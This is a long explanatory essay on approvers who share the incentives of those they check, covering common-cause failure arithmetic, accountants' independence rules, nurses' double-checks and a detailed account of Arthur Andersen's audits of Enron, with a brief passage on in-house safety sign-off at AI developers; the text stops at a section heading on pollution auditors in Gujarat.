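# When approvers share the incentives of those they approve: Enron's auditor, Boeing's in-house certifiers and safety sign-off at AI developers

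## What a second approval is worth when both approvers have the same interest

Many decisions that could harm the public need the consent of an approver, a person or body other than the person who wants to go ahead. A publicly traded company must have an outside auditor examine its accounts. An aircraft manufacturer needs a certificate from an aviation authority before airlines can fly passengers in a new type of aircraft. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable AI models, have staff who assess a model before its release. A safety sign-off is the formal decision that a product or AI model is safe enough to use or release.

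The party that wants an approval often pays the approver. The energy company Enron paid the firm Arthur Andersen to audit it, Boeing paid the employees who certified parts of its 737 MAX airliner on the government's behalf, and AI developers pay the people who sign off on their models. These approvers can still refuse, but they may lose a client or a job if they do.

The classic reason for asking two parties instead of one comes from computer security. Separation of privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), holds that a lock needing two keys is more robust than a lock needing one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys. Once they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. The paper gives the examples of a bank safe-deposit box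 and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

Two keys can be made mostly independent by storing them apart, since stealing one does not make the other easier to steal. It is harder to make two people's judgements independent. Two approvers in different buildings may read the same test report, answer to the same executive and lose the same bonus if the launch slips. Any of these could sway both approvers at once, and a single breach of trust would then be enough to defeat the safeguard.

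### The arithmetic of two approvers

Suppose an approver misses 10% of unsafe designs, and a second approver with the same miss rate reviews whatever the first approves. If their judgements are independent, the second misses a tenth of the unsafe designs the first missed, so together they miss 1% (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

If both approvers feel a pressure that makes them approve whatever is in front of them in 5% of cases, and they work as before in the other 95%, together they miss 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or 5.95%. That is about six times the 1% they miss without the pressure. These numbers are invented for illustration, and real rates could be far higher or lower.

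Suppose a shared pressure leads every approver to pass an unsafe design in a fraction *s* of cases, and in the rest each approver independently misses the problem at a rate *m*. Then the share of unsafe designs that gets past all *n* approvers is *s* + (1 − *s*) × *mⁿ*. Adding approvers shrinks the second term towards zero but does not change the first.

| Approvers | Missed, no shared pressure | Missed, shared pressure in 5% of cases |
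|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.095% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0095% |

Adding more signatures never brings the right-hand column below 5%. Better approvers don't help much either. If training halves each approver's own miss rate, from 10% to 5%, the pair's miss rate is still 5.2%. Halving the shared pressure instead lowers it to about 3.5%.

Part of the damage in the table comes from pressure raising each approver's miss rate from 10% to 14.5%. But two independent approvers who each missed 14.5% would together miss only 2.1%. The rest of the gap, from 2.1% to 5.95%, arises because the approvers in the table fail on the same designs.

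Engineers call this common-cause failure. One cause defeats several safeguards at once, so adding more of the same kind does not help. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to estimate it for reactors, where duplicate pumps and generators are the main defence against breakdown. The simplest method in the NRC's risk handbook, the beta factor model, splits a component's chance of failure into an independent part and a part shared with every other component in its group. The shared fraction is called β, and in the invented example it is about a third (0.05 ÷ 0.145). The model ignores causes that defeat only some of the components in a group. Nuclear analysts usually prefer more detailed models, but the NRC still considers this one useful where data on shared causes are scarce.

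Shared causes are often organisational. The NRC's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018) gives a poor maintenance process as an example, and treats such factors as part of the environment around the components. It also describes a recurring dispute in which analysts put considerable effort into showing that a failure was a one-off, by testing the duplicate equipment or by finding small differences between its parts and those of the failed unit. In doing so, they often overlook the organisational deficiency that caused the failure and could have affected the duplicate too. It is easy to make the same mistake with two approvers, who can differ in training, temperament and department and still depend on the same manager.

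A hard floor like the 5% exists in practice only if the pressure reaches every approver one might add. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, a 1983 handbook method also from the nuclear industry, has no such floor. It assumes that one human failure makes the next more likely, by an amount that depends on how closely the two tasks are related. Under what the handbook calls high dependence, a task with a basic failure rate *k* fails with probability (1 + *k*)/2 once the preceding task has failed. If *k* is 10%, that probability is 55%, so both tasks fail 5.5% of the time, close to the figure for shared pressure. A third approver with the same dependence on the second would lower the rate to about 3%. Each further approver would lower it again, but far less than an independent one would.

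There is little reason to trust the handbook's figures as measurements. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) notes that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. The paper's own estimates of dependence, from students running a simulated reactor, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions. Each estimate is based on one or two cases in 12 to 16 trials where both actions failed, and the same student performed both actions, so the estimates are weak evidence about two separate approvers.

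Hospitals offer more direct evidence, because many require a second nurse to check a drug before a patient receives it. The review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out the second check more than 90% of the time, but only about 1% of the checks were fully independent. In most of the rest, the first nurse's information or behaviour had primed the second, and these primed checks did not significantly reduce errors. An ethnography of children's wards, *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, traces the habit to a rule that two registered nurses must sign. Nurses who were short of staff and time gave the second signature without doing a second check. One said "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today" to explain why she saw no need to repeat the process for a familiar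 dose.

Some evidence does favor a second check. A classic study cited in *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. That reduction is much smaller than an independent check should produce. A second nurse who caught nine in ten of the errors the first nurse missed would have brought the rate down to about 0.3.

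None of these nurses stood to gain from a wrong dose. Their checks lost independence because they shared information and because, as the same article notes, double-checking diffuses responsibility. Diffused responsibility can cancel the benefit of a second check even when the approvers are under no shared pressure. If each of two approvers relies on the other and becomes careless enough to miss a third of unsafe designs, together they miss 11%, which is more than one careful approver would miss alone. A shared financial interest adds to these problems.

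### Independence in fact and in appearance

Accountants have developed the most detailed vocabulary for independence. IESBA (2024), the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, distinguishes two kinds. Independence in fact, which the code calls independence of mind, means that no interest in the outcome sways the approver's judgement. Independence in appearance means that an informed outsider would have no reason to doubt the approver's impartiality.

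Independence in fact can differ from independence in appearance. An auditor may have no visible tie to a client and still be desperate to please it, or may be scrupulous even though their sister is its finance director. Outsiders cannot inspect a state of mind, so independence rules mostly cover what outsiders can see, such as shareholdings, fees, family ties and previous jobs. Compliance with these rules is therefore good evidence of independence in appearance but weaker evidence of independence in fact.

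IESBA sorts the circumstances that endanger an accountant's judgement into five threats. The examples here follow its own:

- Self-interest: an auditor owns shares in the client.
- Self-review: a firm installs a client's financial systems and then reports on how well they work.
- Advocacy: an auditor lobbies for legislation on the client's behalf.
- Familiarity: an auditor has worked on the same client's accounts for many years.
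- Intimidation: an accountant learns that a promotion will not happen unless he accepts an improper accounting treatment.

A threat in this sense is a reason for concern, not proof that anyone has given in to it. The accountant has to judge whether an informed outsider would find the threat acceptable. If not, the accountant must remove the circumstance that creates it, apply a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or give up the work.

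Under the IESBA code, a fee that the client negotiates and pays always creates a self-interest threat and may create an intimidation threat, although IESBA adds that the people who use company accounts generally accept this way of paying auditors. One possible safeguard it lists is a review by a suitable professional who took no part in the audit. The code's definition of such a reviewer requires knowledge, experience, authority and objectivity, but not a different employer. A reviewer from the same firm can catch the audit team's slips, but the firm that pays the reviewer also collects the client's fee, and against that pressure the review is worth about as much as the second signature in the table. Elsewhere, IESBA suggests having another firm redo part of the work, which it thinks might address all five threats.

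### Capture, fraud and honest error

Outsiders cannot tell from the result why an approver passed something unsafe. But different causes need different remedies, and a second approval helps much more with some causes than with others.

In an honest error, the approver tries to get the answer right but fails through lack of skill, time or information. The accountants' code deals with this under competence and due care. In fraud, the approver signs something he believes to be false or misleading, which the code's rule on integrity forbids. Capture lies between the two. An approver is captured when he comes to serve the interests of the party he is meant to check, with or without bribery or intent, and he may sincerely believe every judgement he signs. The corresponding rule is objectivity, which covers bias, conflict of interest and undue influence, and IESBA recognises that bias can be unconscious.

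One way to tell capture from honest error is to look at a series of decisions, since a single one seldom settles the matter. An approver who is merely careless should sometimes block safe products as well as pass unsafe ones, while a captured approver's mistakes tend to favour the party that wants approval.

Second approvals work well against a lone fraudster, and against honest errors if the approvers do not share the same faulty information. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned that hiring more guards for nuclear sites raises the odds that one of them is working with terrorists. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn agreed but replied that a larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule, so that no insider is ever alone where he could cause a catastrophe. Bunn's argument works because the second guard has no reason to want what the first one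 wants. Capture removes that condition, because if the same employer or client has won over both approvers, neither needs to deceive the other.

### Three arrangements

Approvers who depend on the party they check mostly work under one of three arrangements. IESBA wrote its list of five threats for accountants, but all five also apply to engineers and AI researchers with little adjustment.

An outside firm paid by the client whose work it approves, as Andersen was, faces a self-interest threat from the fee and an intimidation threat from the client's power to replace it. Intimidation can also be subtler, and one of IESBA's examples is an accountant who feels pressured to agree because the client knows more about the question. The familiarity threat grows the longer the firm works for the client. The self-review and advocacy threats depend mainly on what else the firm sells to the client.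 The firm's best protection is its other clients, since it can survive losing one. The partner in charge may be less able to withstand that loss, so IESBA tells firms to weigh a client's importance to the individual partner and the local office as well as to the whole firm.

An employee may instead approve her employer's work on behalf of a regulator, as Boeing's unit members did for the Federal Aviation Administration. Her employer pays her whole salary, so the self-interest threat is usually larger than an audit firm's, and the managers who want the approval may also decide whether she is promoted or dismissed. She works beside the people whose designs she judges and may have helped with the designs, which adds familiarity and self-review threats. If her employer also expects her to argue its case to the regulator, there is an advocacy threat too. But she also has a duty to the regulator,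 which can check her findings and take back the power of approval. This oversight protects her only if the regulator learns that she is under pressure.

In the remaining arrangement, an employee approves for the employer alone, as safety officers at AI developers do. This officer faces the same threats as the regulator's delegate, and owning shares in the company increases the self-interest threat, but unless a law or contract provides otherwise, nobody outside the company has a right to hear the officer's objection. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which argues for outside audits of AI companies, calls it reasonable to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework". The accountants' code requires independence of outside accountants who perform audits and similar work, but only objectivity of accountants employed in business, who may promote their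 employer's position so long as they say nothing false or misleading. If the pressure on them becomes extreme and no safeguard works, the code suggests that they might resign, which leaves the employer free to appoint someone more willing to approve.

A company can combine these arrangements, for instance by hiring an outside firm to check its safety officer's work. The firm has other clients, while the officer has only one employer, so their interests are less alike than those of two officers would be. But the company pays them both, and how much of the shared pressure remains depends on how strongly a fee sways judgement compared with a salary.

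## Arthur Andersen and Enron

Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts every year until Enron, then the seventh largest company in the United States, went bankrupt on December 2, 2001. Andersen depended on Enron for fees, but it was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with thousands of other clients and revenue of roughly $9 billion a year. If an auditor that can survive losing a client is more willing to refuse one, Andersen should have found it easy to refuse Enron.

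Most of the evidence comes from two inquiries. In October 2001, Enron's board set up a committee to examine the company's dealings with partnerships run by Enron employees. William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school, led the committee. Its conclusions and his testimony are in *Collapse of Enron* (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, 2005). The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations conducted the other inquiry and reported its findings in *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). Its staff interviewed 13 directors and subpoenaed over a million pages of documents.

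### What an auditor's opinion certifies

A company's managers write its accounts, and an outside auditor gives an opinion on them. A clean opinion means that, in the auditor's judgement, the accounts fairly present the company's finances under generally accepted accounting principles, with no error large enough to matter to an investor. The auditor examines the company's internal controls and tests only a sample of transactions, because testing all of them would cost too much, so a clean opinion offers reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee. It does not cover how well managers run the company or whether its shares are worth buying.

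A public company cannot meet its filing requirements without an auditor's opinion on its accounts, so an auditor can usually force managers to change the accounts by refusing to sign.

Accounts can comply with every accounting rule and still be misleading. In *United States v. Simon* (1969), a federal appeals court held that compliance was evidence of an auditor's good faith but not conclusive proof of it. The critical test was whether the accounts "as a whole" fairly presented the company's position. Enron's managers designed many transactions to satisfy each rule while giving investors a false picture overall, and some of the transactions broke the rules as well.

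### How Enron kept debt and losses off its books

Enron's trading business needed a good credit rating, and its power plants and other large projects took years to recover their costs. More borrowing would have endangered the rating, and issuing new shares would have reduced earnings per share. Enron's managers therefore moved assets and debt into separate entities that did not appear on Enron's balance sheet. By October 2000 these entities held about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets.

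A company must normally include in its accounts any entity it controls. Accountants made an exception for special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships set up for a narrow task. For the exception to apply, an independent owner had to control the entity, invest equity worth at least 3% of its assets, and keep that money at risk throughout. The entity could borrow the other 97%.

Chewco, a partnership formed in 1997, shows how little separated an acceptable structure from an unacceptable one. Enron and the California state pension fund jointly owned an investment partnership called JEDI, and because they shared control, JEDI's debt stayed off Enron's books. When Enron wanted to buy out the pension fund for $383 million, it needed a new partner to keep the debt off. Michael Kopper, an Enron employee who worked for the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, set up Chewco to be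 that partner. Its money came from three places:

- $240 million that Barclays Bank lent and Enron guaranteed
- $132 million that JEDI itself advanced
- $11.5 million described as equity

Three per cent of the total is $11.5 million, so on paper Chewco just met the minimum. But Barclays had supplied $11.4 million of the equity too, under documents that let the bank call the money a loan while Enron called it an investment. The bank also required $6.6 million in a cash reserve account as security, and JEDI provided the money. Because the bank could recover that much from the account, at most $4.9 million of the equity was at risk, or 1.3% of the total, less than half the minimum. Enron should have included both Chewco and JEDI in its accounts from the start. Because it did not, its 1997 accounts left out $711 million of debt.

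In 1999 the board let Fastow run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, whose main business was trading with Enron, so he was on both sides of the deals. Near the end of two quarters that year, Enron sold the partnerships interests in seven assets, which took the assets off its balance sheet and let it record gains on some of them. Enron later bought back five, and the partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset seemed to have lost value. Fastow received at least $30 million from LJM1 and LJM2.

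The largest distortion came from four entities called the Raptors. Enron owned stakes in other companies and had already counted their rising value as profit, so it would have had to report any fall in value as a loss. A company can hedge against such losses by paying an outsider to cover them. Enron could not easily find outsiders to hedge investments this large and hard to sell, so it created the Raptors to act as the outsiders.

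The first Raptor received Enron shares, and rights to shares, worth about $537 million. Because the Raptor could not sell or pledge the shares for three years, Enron valued them at about 35% less. The $187 million difference was the Raptor's main cushion for paying Enron's claims. LJM2 added $30 million as the outside equity, bringing the cushion to $217 million. But the Raptor's designers understood that it would not start hedging until LJM2 had received $41 million back. Enron therefore paid the Raptor $41 million for an option on Enron's own shares, and LJM2 had little left to lose once it received its money.

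Suppose Enron's investments then fell by $100 million. The Raptor would owe Enron $100 million, and Enron would report no loss. But the Raptor would have to pay mostly with the shares Enron had given it, and if Enron's share price also fell by about 35%, the $187 million cushion would be gone. Powers told the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation that Enron was in essence hedging with itself. Enron's corporate secretary had noted the flaw when directors first considered the scheme in May 2000: "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." Both the investments and the shares fell in late 2000 and early 2001.

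Enron reported $1.5 billion in pre-tax earnings from the third quarter of 2000 to the third quarter of 2001, excluding the cost of closing down the Raptors. Without the Raptors, it would have reported $429 million.

### Approvers who relied on each other

Andersen's staff saw the problem with LJM before the venture existed. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, a member of the Professional Standards Group, which advised Andersen's auditors on difficult accounting questions, called the idea of a venture run by Enron's finance chief "terrible from a business point of view". He asked why any director in his right mind would approve it. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, replied that he "really couldn't agree more". But he told Neuhausen that Andersen would accept the venture on condition that Enron's chief executive, general counsel and board approved it.

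The board approved LJM1 in a special telephone meeting, with little debate. Directors later told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had reasonably relied on assurances from management, the company's lawyers and Andersen. When the board's finance committee considered the first Raptor a year later, Enron's managers reported that Andersen was comfortable with it. The auditor and the board thus each treated the other's consent as a safeguard. Nurses' double-checks can fail in the same way, but Andersen and Enron's directors also had money at stake.

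Enron paid its directors about $350,000 each in cash and shares in 2000, more than twice the average for large American companies. Several also had other ties to the company. Lord Wakeham, a chartered accountant, sat on the board's audit committee, which oversees the outside auditor, while Enron paid him $72,000 a year for consulting. Enron paid another director, John Urquhart, $493,914 for consulting in 2000.

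In February 1999 Andersen warned Enron's audit committee, at least in general terms, by giving members a one-page table that rated several of the company's accounting practices as high risk. No one on the committee asked for a second opinion. Duncan wrote on his own copy of the table that "we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". A colleague, Thomas Bauer, confirmed through his lawyer that the note reflected what they told the committee. Robert Jaedicke, the former accounting professor who chaired the committee, remembered hearing that Enron's transactions were complex but not that its accounting pushed limits. He said that when directors asked the auditors in private how they felt, they usually said they were comfortable. Both accounts could be true, since Andersen recommended no change in practice and a director could easily have taken the table as a formality.

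### What Andersen stood to lose

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million for 2000. About $25 million was for the audit, and the other $27 million was for consulting, tax and other non-audit services.

Some of this work required Andersen to judge its own work. In the 1990s Enron had handed much of its internal audit to Andersen. Internal auditors check their own company's controls and report to its board, and an outside auditor then decides how far to trust those controls. Enron called this arrangement an "integrated audit", and most of its directors saw it as an advantage. Andersen also billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco transactions, on top of its regular audit fees. It billed about $1.3 million for its work on the Raptors, which it advised on from their design to their termination, so an Andersen auditor who rejected them would have been rejecting his own firm's advice.

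Andersen and Enron also had personal ties. Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, had worked at Andersen. So had Sherron Watkins, the Enron vice president who warned its chairman, Kenneth Lay, about the Raptors in August 2001. Auditors who deal with former colleagues face the familiarity threat described in the accountants' code, and those who hope to work for a client have another reason to please it.

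Enron's $52 million, though, was only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and the rest depended on the firm's reputation. A partner thinking only of Andersen's total income would have had good reason to give up Enron rather than risk a scandal.

The Houston office had much more to lose. Even if it had brought in a twentieth of Andersen's worldwide revenue, a generous assumption for one city, that would have been $450 million a year. Enron's fees would have made up more than a tenth of that if Houston collected them all. Enron accounted for a still larger share of Duncan's work, because he had led the Enron team since 1997. Stephen Goddard, the head of the Houston office, had run the team before him and so was unlikely to be a detached judge of its work.

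So the people who made the everyday decisions about Enron's accounts were the most financially dependent on Enron. An outsider looking at Enron's share of Andersen's firm-wide revenue, the easiest figure to calculate, would have missed this and thought Andersen was safe.

Senior partners outside Houston had a chance to correct for this. In risk reviews for 1999 and 2000, Andersen's internal reviewers put Enron in the "maximum" category and listed "form over substance transactions" among the reasons. On February 5, 2001, 14 partners met to decide whether to keep the client. One of them, Michael Jones, wrote in an email the next day that they had discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, the amounts kept off the balance sheet and Enron's aggressive structuring. They kept Enron because Andersen appeared to have "the appropriate people and processes in place". Jones also wrote that they could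 foresee fees reaching $100 million a year and were not troubled by the amount as long as the nature of the work was acceptable.

The forecast shows that the partners considered the money, but not that it decided the matter. Even $100 million would have been only about 1% of the firm's revenue. The partners may have believed that their controls worked, or relied on the Houston office's account of the risks. But a week later Duncan told Enron's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the adequacy of the company's related-party disclosures and would give a clean opinion. According to the Powers committee, Andersen did not tell the audit committee about the partners' serious reservations.

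### How Enron had Carl Bass removed

The partners relied in part on the Professional Standards Group, whose members did not earn their living from a single client. One member, Houston partner Carl Bass, began objecting to Enron's accounting in 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*.

Bass questioned how Enron could book a $50 million gain on a video-on-demand venture with the rental chain Blockbuster. He later wrote to a superior in Chicago that both of them had expressed concern but the client's accounting "nonetheless was sustained". He also objected to the Raptors. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* describes emails, released by a House committee, in which he admitted to "a jaded view of these transactions" and noted that a $100 million loss on an internet investment should otherwise have appeared in Enron's accounts.

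When some of the Raptors ran short of money, Enron proposed that the successful ones cover the losses of two that had failed. Bass and his colleague John Stewart concluded that the plan did not satisfy the rules. Neuhausen testified at Andersen's criminal trial in 2002 that Duncan's team disregarded their advice. He thought Duncan had "pushed to excess on aggressive interpretation". Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules* adds that the team then approved another way to deal with the shortfall. Bass disagreed with that too, saying it was no "substantive fix".

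Enron's managers learned of his objections, although Bass said he had never complained to them about the Raptors. He wrote that he was "perplexed as to how the client even knows I was consulted". An Andersen executive's handwritten notes include the line "Client sees need to replace Carl". In March 2001, the month after the partners decided to keep Enron as a client, the group took Bass off all Enron matters. By his own account, he had also lost his role in auditing an Enron subsidiary in 1999 because the company found him "too rule-oriented". Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, had visited Enron's headquarters in February. Enron directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that they had not known about the visit or the removal.

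Bass had made a real second check, but several memos in the Houston team's files recorded him as supporting aspects of the Raptors that he had not supported. The team corrected the memos only in the autumn of 2001, and anyone who read them before then would have believed that a specialist had agreed.

Bass's removal is a different failure from the one in the arithmetic of two approvers, where a shared pressure makes both say yes. Bass said no, and his emails suggest that he was independent in fact. But the audit team needed only his advice, not his consent, so he was never fully an approver. A veto for the Professional Standards Group might have stopped the Raptors, because the group had less to lose from Enron's departure than the Houston office did. The group would also have needed protection from the client, because a company that can choose which specialist reviews its accounts can keep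 asking for another until one agrees.

Bass's objections did not protect him. The Texas State Board of Public Accountancy's *Texas Board Seeks Disciplinary Action Against Seven Accountants Involved in Enron Case* (2005) named him and Bauer among those it accused over the audits of Enron and its subsidiaries. The board later revoked both men's licences for violating professional standards in their audits, and the two sides were still in dispute nearly a decade after Enron's collapse, according to the Associated Press' *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron*. A former accounting professor said Bass deserved a medal instead, CBS News reported. Whether or not the board was right, other auditors could conclude from the case that objecting can harm them and offers little legal protection.

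### Collapse and prosecution

In September 2001 Andersen withdrew its support for the Raptors' accounting, and Enron shut them down. On October 16 the company announced a $544 million after-tax loss and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity. Most of that cut corrected an accounting method that Andersen had advocated and then found to break the rules. In November Enron also restated its accounts back to 1997 to include Chewco, JEDI and an LJM1 entity. Investors sold their shares, credit agencies cut Enron's rating, and the company filed for bankruptcy within weeks.

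Meanwhile, Andersen's Houston staff destroyed large quantities of Enron papers. On October 10, Michael Odom, a Houston partner, discussed the firm's document-retention policy at a training session. Two days later, Nancy Temple, an in-house lawyer, emailed him a reminder of it. Bass testified that he had not taken Odom's talk as an instruction to shred, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Partner Denies Orders to Shred*. The shredding stopped in November, after the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sent a subpoena.

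Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice, and a jury convicted it in June 2002 after a six-week trial (Brickey, 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer, and the firm, which had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, almost entirely disappeared. Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in response to Enron and other scandals.

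In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction because the judge's instructions to the jury were faulty. They allowed jurors to convict even if Andersen's staff honestly believed they were acting lawfully, and did not require jurors to link the shredding to any particular proceeding the staff had in mind. Neither the conviction nor the reversal shows whether the audits were honest, because the charge concerned only the destruction of documents.

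### Capture and the rival explanations

Andersen said in its defence that Enron had deceived it. In a statement reproduced in Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), the firm admitted an error of judgement over one partnership, said Enron had withheld necessary information about another, and insisted that the audit met professional standards. The error concerned LJM1. The Powers committee noted that Berardino had told Congress Andersen was simply wrong to conclude that LJM1 could stay off Enron's books. The withheld information concerned Chewco. Berardino testified in December 2001 that Andersen knew $11.4 million had come from a large international financial institution, but not that cash collateral secured part of it.

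The restatement makes it possible to measure how much this defence covers. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| Year | Net income first reported | Removed because of Chewco and JEDI | Removed because of LJM1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 0 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 0 |
| 1999 | 893 | 153 | 95 |
| 2000 | 979 | 91 | 8 |
| Total | 2,680 | 405 | 103 |

If Andersen's account of Chewco is true, Enron's deception explains about 80% of the income the company had to take back. That account is open to some doubt because Andersen reviewed the transaction in 1997, billed Enron $80,000 for the review, and knew about the $16.6 million payment from JEDI that supplied the collateral. Its staff also traced the cash in JEDI's records. The Powers Report could not establish whether that work should have led Andersen to the reserve accounts.

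Defenders of the firm add that once Andersen discovered the truth about Chewco, it notified the SEC and the Justice Department, withdrew its opinion and required Enron to correct its accounts. A deceived auditor should do all of this, but by then journalists and the SEC were already asking about Fastow's partnerships, and silence would have been dangerous for Andersen too.

The Raptors inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion. The table leaves them out because Enron recorded most of their cost as a new loss in October 2001 and did not restate earlier profits for it. The claim that Enron deceived Andersen is much weaker here, because Andersen's accountants helped design the Raptors and its own specialists identified what was wrong.

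Loose accounting rules also contributed. The 3% minimum for outside equity was low, and deciding who controlled an entity was a matter of judgement. Powers testified that Enron could have kept some of the assets and debts off its balance sheet if it had structured the transactions correctly. The rules help explain why investors could not see so much of Enron's business, and why an auditor could defend much of the accounting in good faith. But they do not explain why Andersen approved entities that failed even the 3% test, or why it let Enron violate a basic accounting principle by using its own shares to cancel losses in its income statement.

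Ordinary error is harder to rule out. The transactions were very complicated, and the accounting for LJM1 may have been a mistake. The restated errors all favoured Enron, which is some evidence that Andersen was captured. But a careless, impartial auditor would also have left mostly flattering errors in the published accounts, because Enron's accountants would have protested at once against any error that lowered its profits.

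The Bass episode makes it easier to distinguish between the explanations. Andersen had the right answer on the Raptors from the people it employed to provide it. The Houston team overrode them, and the firm then removed one of them to please the client. An honest mistake, deception by Enron or vague rules cannot account for that. Capture does not require bad faith, so Duncan may still have sincerely believed that his interpretation was defensible. His "on board" note reads as if he saw the risks and had persuaded himself that they were acceptable.

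The inquiry most critical of Andersen had its own problem with independence in appearance. In the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen spokesman said that Enron's board had handpicked the committee that wrote the report, that its conclusions were "extremely self-serving" and that the committee had rebuffed Andersen's offers of information. One of the committee's three members, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the finance committee that considered the Raptors, and Enron had given $250,000 to Powers's law school. However, Winokur took no part in judging the board, the other two members found that the board had failed in its duties, and the committee said Andersen had refused interviews. The best evidence on Bass comes from Andersen's own emails and its partners' testimony, so it does not depend on the committee.

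It is uncertain how much the fees contributed, because nobody can observe how Duncan would have treated the Raptors if they had belonged to a client he could easily afford to lose. The SEC also brought cases over the accounts of two other Andersen clients, Waste Management and Sunbeam. According to a memo by the SEC (2002), prosecutors planned to have an official testify that Andersen had learned from those investigations how much its Enron papers would matter. Trouble at three clients suggests that Andersen's weakness went beyond the Houston office's reliance on Enron, perhaps to a firm-wide habit of accommodating clients. Fees could have produced that habit too, but so could poor training or weak internal review.

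## Whether payment changes an approver's judgement

Researchers have compared accountants, pollution auditors and bond-rating agencies under different payment arrangements, because a single case such as Enron's cannot show how much payment sways an approver.

The argument against letting a party pay its own approver has four premises:

1. Approvers depend on the parties whose work they approve.
2. Dependence biases their judgement, whether or not they intend it.
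3. The bias is large enough to matter.
4. Concern for their reputation does not correct it.

Dependence is the easiest of the four premises to establish. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes auditors as "hired, paid, and even fired" by the organisations they audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every market for outside audits they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. The degree of dependence varies, but the serious disagreements are about the other three premises.

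### Bias without intent

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argued that the main problem in auditing is unintentional bias rather than fraud. Bookkeeping often calls for subjective judgement and auditors have close relationships with their clients, so even honest and meticulous auditors can distort the numbers. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) called this "moral seduction" and used it to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

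*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on this question. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. The researchers told half of the auditors that the company had hired them as its outside auditor, and the other half that they were working for an investor considering putting money into it. Those working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. The gap is about 0.37 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect, and chance alone would produce one at least that large in about 4% of such experiments.

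All the participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, and their consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". Both facts probably made them wary, which may be why they rejected most of the accounting. They also had no real client to please and nothing to lose by refusing, so real pressure could have a larger effect. But the experiment cannot show which group was biased. Auditors who think they are protecting an investor may be too strict, which could account for some of the eight points.

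The eight points matter because a second approver under the same pressure would do little to reduce the damage. Suppose that none of the accounting deserved approval, and that working for the company adds a pressure that sways every approver on the same cases. Two approvers who each missed 21% of the bad accounting would together pass about 4% of it if their errors were independent, but about 14% if they shared the pressure.

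The second experiment separated the effect of money from that of loyalty. Moore and his colleagues recruited 112 people, mostly young adults, and put them in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about a company for sale. Each agent advised their buyer or seller, then privately gave the researchers an estimate of the company's value. Agents earned a $3 bonus if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's figure, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

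Some agents received a flat $9, some received more when their principal got a better price, and some depended on the principal to award them further business afterwards. The pay scheme made no significant difference to their private estimates, and agents on a flat fee were biased too. But with 56 agents split across two roles and three schemes, each combination had only about nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The sums were also tiny compared with an audit fee.

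The agents knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'. In the third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their principals. Sellers' agents still gave higher private values than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Agents who never met their principals seemed somewhat less biased than the rest, but the difference could be due to chance. When offered a bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, 57% of the agents took it, though only 25% were that close.

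If these results carry over to professionals, a flat fee does not make an approver neutral as long as she sees herself as working for the party she approves. Heavier penalties for fraud might not help much either, because they deter only people who know they are doing wrong.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

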